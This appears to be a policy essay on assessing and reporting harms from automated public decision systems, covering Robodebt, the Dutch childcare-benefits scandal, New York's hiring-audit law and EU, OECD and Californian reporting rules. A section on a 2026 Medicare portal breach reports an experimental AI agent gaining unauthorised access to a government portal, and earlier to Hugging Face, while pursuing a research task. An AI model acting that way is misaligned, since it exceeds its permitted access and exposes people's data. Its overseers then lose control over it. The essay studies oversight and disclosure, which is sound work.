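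Almost any serious assessment would have found the flaw. If asked who was likely to be affected, the agency would have had to name casual workers and students. It could also have tested the method on 100 old files that contained payslips. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme began as a pilot. That was not enough, because a pilot reveals errors only if somebody compares its results with the right answers.

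But the government would have learned little from an assessment that its lawyers hadn't already told it. The error in Robodebt was ignored, and the people who could have stopped the scheme had reasons not to. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

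Article 27 probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt, because the AI Act excludes simple rules like dividing a number by 26. The data protection assessment would be the relevant European safeguard. The EU's rights agency, FRA, argues in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that authorities should read the Act's definition of AI broadly, because simple systems can also do serious harm. Robodebt is a strong argument for changing the definition itself, since even a broad reading may not cover such a simple calculation.

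### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. It used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with high scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

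The authority also treated small mistakes harshly. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell into lasting debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Even a basic assessment should have caught the use of nationality, because it was on the list of the model's inputs. The repayment rule was harder to catch because it wasn't part of the software, and an assessment of the model alone would have missed it. An assessment under Article 27 covers more, because the deployer must describe the process in which it uses the system and the harm that may follow. A deployer who answered honestly would have had to mention that a high score could lead to a demand for the full amount.

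Here too, people inside and outside the authority knew of the problem. In 2017 one of its lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the national ombudsman publicly criticised it. Most parents still waited years for any remedy.

### New York City's hiring audits

If governments can ignore what they know, making assessments compulsory and public may not change anything. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year, post the results online and notify candidates.

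The audits report impact ratios. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers could confirm 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

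The employers without audits may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets that test. If only 20 of the 267 employers used tools in this way, the 14 audits would mean that 70 percent complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7 percent. Outsiders can't tell how many did, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

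Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), people in the auditing industry reported that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with the worst results have the most reason to hide them, because a published ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day.

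The audits can also vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined the first two years of the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of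 complaints.

The city has also been slow to improve its own use of AI. In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit of city agencies, the comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, meant to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints, was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall would say only that the work was progressing and that the budget included six posts.

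The law did have some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether candidates in New York faced less discrimination, because the audited tools can't be compared with the unaudited ones.

### Paperwork, review and publication

Critics object that compulsory assessments turn into paperwork, and there is evidence for this beyond New York. FRA based its report on 38 interviews with AI providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical problems and business risks. Nobody who worked on AI in education mentioned the right to education. Many also relied on human oversight to prevent harm, which is weak protection if nobody has tested whether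 the people doing the oversight can prevent it.

The interviews took place before the AI Act's duties applied, so they show only how organisations behave without those duties. Several interviewees expected the Act to help them assess risks better, and some asked for templates and training. A template would help a conscientious office that doesn't know where to start, but it would do less for an office that wants to launch on time, because that office can fill in every box with the empty answers in the table above.

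FRA concludes that self-assessment works only if independent bodies with enough money and expertise oversee it. The workload seems manageable. If a country's public bodies introduced 1,000 high-risk systems a year and each review took 80 hours, the reviews would take 80,000 hours, or the work of about 50 full-time staff. If reviewers checked every system that can cut off someone's income and a random fifth of the rest, they could manage with far fewer staff, and no office could be sure of avoiding review.

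A reviewer needs more than independence. Australia had an ombudsman and an information commissioner throughout Robodebt, and the Royal Commission severely criticised both offices. A reviewer also needs access to the legal advice and test results as well as the completed form, and the power to delay a launch. Canada's questionnaire partly meets these needs by requiring expert review and publication for riskier systems. Green would go further and require agencies to win public approval before launch.

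Publication costs less than review, and it works even when the official reviewer is timid. If the 2014 legal advice had been public when Robodebt began, a welfare lawyer could have used it to challenge the scheme in court in the first year. But New York shows that publication fails when the organisation decides for itself whether it has to publish and is harmed by publishing bad news. A better rule would base the duty to publish on what a tool is for, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do for high-risk systems. It would also put every assessment in one public register, so that people could see if one was missing. The EU will have a database of high-risk systems, but FRA notes that deployers don't necessarily have to make their assessments fully public.

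An office may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact signs of fraud it looks for, but it can still publish the error rates for each group, the harms it expects and the name of the official who accepted those harms. Private companies' fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. A regulator could receive their full audit results in confidence and publish a summary. Employers would then have less reason to hide a bad audit, but job seekers would depend on the regulator to act on it.

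## How harm would be reported once a system is in use

Even if the benefits office assesses its system carefully before launch, it will learn of some harms only afterwards, such as those that arise when claimants change their behaviour. An incident report notifies an authority or the public that a system in use has caused harm or nearly done so. A rule requiring such reports must specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast, what the recipient publishes, and what happens next.

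Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the choices in designing a reporting system into seven, starting with the policy's goal, which affects the rest. For example, if the goal is to get wrongly refused claimants their money, reports must make it possible to trace them, but if it is to warn other offices, a good description of the fault is enough.

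### Why single complaints hide a pattern

Suppose the office refuses 20,000 of its 100,000 claims a year, 2,500 of them wrongly. People paid weekly receive 2,000 of the refusals, and half of those are wrong because the system misreads weekly wages. Of the other 18,000 refusals, 1,500 are wrong for unrelated reasons.

A weekly-paid cleaner sees only her own letter, which says her income is too high. This looks like a mistake in her own case, or the result of a payslip she sent late. She may not know that software made the decision, and she can't know that 999 other people got the same wrong answer. If she appeals and wins, an appeal officer corrects her income figure and closes the file.

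Suppose 10 percent of wrongly refused claimants who are paid weekly appeal, along with about 27 percent of other wrongly refused claimants and 2 percent of rightly refused claimants. Appeal officers correct 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see and uphold all the right ones.

| | Paid weekly | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Appeals | 120 | 730 |
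| Successful appeals | 80 | 320 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 67% | 44% |
| Wrongful refusals in an audit of 200 | about 100 | about 17 |

If four officers share the appeals, each sees about 30 from weekly-paid claimants in a year, scattered among about 180 others, so none of them is likely to notice a pattern. Their manager sees from the totals that weekly-paid claimants account for only a fifth of the successful appeals.

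The success rates are a better clue, but they depend on who appeals. If weekly-paid claimants appealed only when they were certain of winning, they would have a high success rate even if the system treated them well. The office therefore needs an audit in which caseworkers take 200 refusals at random from each group and decide them again using the payslips. At 20 minutes each, the 400 claims would take one person about 133 hours, or a month's work. The results would put the error rate between 43 and 57 percent for weekly-paid refusals and between about 5 and 12 percent for the others, a gap too large to be due to chance.

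The office has to sample each group separately. If it drew one sample of 400 from all refusals, a group that received 1 percent of them would contribute about four. Comparing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one harmless difference will look like a fault. Drawing a fresh sample from the flagged group before reporting anything would remove most of these false alarms.

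Without an audit, the office might truthfully announce that more than 99 percent of its decisions go unchallenged, since it receives only 850 appeals a year, but this would prove little. The 400 successful appeals imply that 500 wrongly refused people appealed. The total number wrongly refused could be 500, 2,500 or 10,000, depending on whether all of them appealed, a fifth or a twentieth. When Michigan reviewed the computer-made fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed most of them. Appeals do not reveal wrongful payments, so the office should also audit a sample of its grants.

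### Three sets of rules compared

The office isn't obliged to tell anyone when it finds a pattern. The nearest thing to a general duty to report in Europe is Article 73 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), which covers high-risk systems, including those for public benefits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out a voluntary format for reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models.

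| | AI Act, Article 73 | OECD format | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Similar harms, whether or not they are serious, and hazards that could plausibly lead to them | Mainly catastrophic harm, and death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model |
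| Who reports | The provider | Anyone, including the people affected | The developer; the public may |
| To whom | The authority supervising AI products where the incident occurred | Whichever body adopts the format | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or infrastructure | No deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
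| What the recipient publishes | Nothing required | Each country decides | A yearly anonymised summary |
| What follows | The provider investigates and corrects; the authority acts within 7 days | Nothing required | The office reviews the report |

### Would a wrongful refusal count?

A thousand wrongful refusals might not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. But a malfunction is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The closest listed harm is a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and misreading someone's wages may breach only national benefits law. If most weekly-paid claimants were women or migrants, the office might be indirectly discriminating against them, which would greatly strengthen the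 case for reporting. An office that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute this for months. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the confusion.

The definition does cover harm that a system causes indirectly. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, gives the example of a doctor who makes the final decision but relies on a system's incorrect analysis. By the same reasoning, having a caseworker sign the refusals wouldn't exempt the office from reporting.

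Making the provider report harm has the advantage that it could see cases from every office using its software. If 30 offices each notice two odd refusals a month, the provider could see all 60. But it can't see who lost their flat, and it has a commercial reason to blame the offices for using its product badly. Article 26 therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

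The provider must also tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is useful for benefits because, if the company corrected the wage calculation without telling anyone, people might never work out which past refusals the old version had caused. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason to miss the deadline.

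The 15-day deadline starts when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. An office that never audits its refusals may not become aware of an incident, in which case the deadline does not start.

It is also unclear when the duty starts. The date given for Article 73 is 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay to December 2027 covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so providers of benefits systems probably have nothing to report until December 2027. The European Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 but was still consulting on a draft that autumn. It says it wants its approach to align with the OECD's.

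### What incident databases miss

The OECD's format would suit the benefits office better. It covers economic harm and includes hazards, so the office could report the wage error before anyone lost money. Perset and colleagues chose its 29 items from 88 in four existing schemes. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

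The number of people affected is optional, so a report about one cleaner could look much like a report about a thousand. The names of the system and the organisation behind it are also optional. This makes reporting easier for a claimant who doesn't know them, but it makes her report harder to connect with anyone else's. Another optional item records how far a person was involved, from systems that only support people to systems that act without them. If people filing reports filled it in, researchers could begin to see how often harm occurs despite human involvement.

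The format doesn't oblige anyone to report, though, and existing databases mostly record incidents that are already public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor was built on reports from reputable news outlets, with a plan to accept submissions from others later. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, has people review each harm or near harm before including it. Both are good sources on incidents that interest journalists, but a cleaner who loses one month's benefit and gives up is unlikely to appear in either. A rise in entries may also reflect more press coverage rather than more harm.

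Dixon and Frase (2025) favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in *AI Incidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For benefits decisions, the most useful citizen reporters might be advice charities. An adviser who has helped 15 weekly-paid people with the same wrong refusal can see a pattern that none of them could see from their own case, and she has no reason to protect the benefits office.

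### American laws on the largest developers

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

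These laws are about catastrophes, such as a model that helps somebody build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The benefits office isn't a frontier developer, and the company that sold it the scoring system probably isn't one either. Even if the system ran on a large developer's model, a family's lost benefit wouldn't resemble the deaths and catastrophic damage that SB 53 addresses. So if an American is wrongly refused benefits, probably nobody has to report it under any of the three laws.

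### The Medicare portal breach

Deadlines can also fail to produce early notice. One well-documented example of late reporting involves a security incident rather than a decision about a person. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model without its usual safeguards. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model had trouble finding the figures and gained non-public access to a portal belonging to Services Australia, which also pays the country's benefits. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

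Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI notified Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From then until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

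OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing past tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It then emailed its notice to an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

According to the notice, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By late September, the company said the model had retrieved some. First reports are often wrong in this way, which is a good reason to require updates, as the EU does in its separate scheme for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the breach, according to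 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better. An official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timeliness and method of the disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and didn't suit a novel incident of this kind. It recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI systems.

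In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 14 days sooner. With a 72-hour limit, it would have heard 26 days sooner. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI didn't know, or the nine days the news took to move through the government. To shorten those, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they run, and give them a contact who reads the notice at once and knows whom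 to call.

A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reports either. Australian organisations already have to notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of Services Australia's reporting between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of 165 breaches 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI told the agency after 29 days, which was sooner than the agency usually told the regulator.

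### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

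The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with a national scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

A pilot who reports gives her name so that NASA's analysts can call her with questions. The analysts then remove her name from the report. The FAA generally won't fine her or suspend her licence for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The analysts send out alerts about hazards and publish examples from the reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads them.

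A benefits system could copy some of this. A caseworker who has seen three strange refusals of weekly-paid claimants may not want to tell the manager who chose the software. She might instead tell an independent body that kept her name secret, and that body could warn the other 29 offices using the same software. The TWA crash happened partly because no such body was collecting confidential reports and warning other airlines.

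Other conditions are missing, though. A pilot usually knows when she has nearly hit something, and she was in danger herself. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal may never find out that it was wrong, and she loses nothing by it. A promise of leniency also gives her less reason to report, because she has no licence to protect and an outside body cannot easily prevent what she does fear, such as a bad appraisal or a missed promotion. If pilots fail to report a hazard, a crash may eventually expose it and bring in investigators, but wrongful refusals can continue for years without any comparable event.

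Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, as NASA cautions about its own data. If reports about weekly wages doubled, the fault might have spread, or a newsletter might have encouraged more people to write in. The benefits office could therefore use confidential reports to decide where to audit, but it would still need the audit to find out how common the fault is.

### Too many reports, or too little candour

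Mandatory reporting could flood regulators, as its critics worry, but that depends mostly on what counts as an incident. Suppose a country has 50 offices like the invented one, and each has to report every refusal it corrects on appeal. The regulator would get 20,000 reports a year. If each took an hour to read, they would occupy more than 12 full-time staff, mostly with unrelated mistakes. If each office instead reported only patterns that an audit had confirmed, perhaps four a year, the regulator would get 200 reports. Five staff could then spend 40 hours on each, enough to question the provider and check whether other offices have the same fault.

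Figures from Australia's data-breach scheme suggest that such numbers are realistic. Business and government together reported 1,113 breaches in 2024, up from 893 in 2023, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). That is a steep rise, but the total is still modest for a whole country. Some late or missing reports may have kept it down.

The other objection, that penalties deter candour, is harder to answer. If a report leads to a fine and bad publicity, the office has a reason not to look for patterns, and under a rule like Article 73 it doesn't miss the deadline if it doesn't know about them. Australia's plans could have a similar effect. Penalties for late notice encourage companies to report, but the review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. A company that might face prosecution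 will have its lawyers check its first report closely.

One remedy is to make the audit compulsory, so that an office can't avoid the duty to report by remaining ignorant. Another is to punish hiding a fault more severely than having one. The American aviation scheme doesn't justify excusing the institution altogether, because it protects the pilot who reports a mistake but doesn't release her airline from paying for a crash. Similarly, the caseworker who reports the wage error should be safe from discipline, but the office should still owe the families what it wrongly withheld.

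Publication can wait in some cases. Announcing a security hole before anyone has fixed it invites attacks, and Australian officials worried that OpenAI would make a public announcement before they were ready. Publishing a wage error, by contrast, helps no attacker and lets claimants recognise their own cases.

Most wrongly refused claimants will still not come forward, so the office has to find them. After appeals have corrected 80 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals of weekly-paid claimants, 920 remain. The office knows how often each claimant is paid, so it can pull the 1,880 weekly-paid refusals that nobody appealed, along with the 40 unsuccessful appeals, and decide them again. At 20 minutes each, this would take one full-time caseworker about five months, or five caseworkers about a month. None of the rules compared above clearly requires this review. Article 73 requires the provider to take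 "corrective action", but a provider could argue that repairing the software was enough, although the repair would help only people who apply later.
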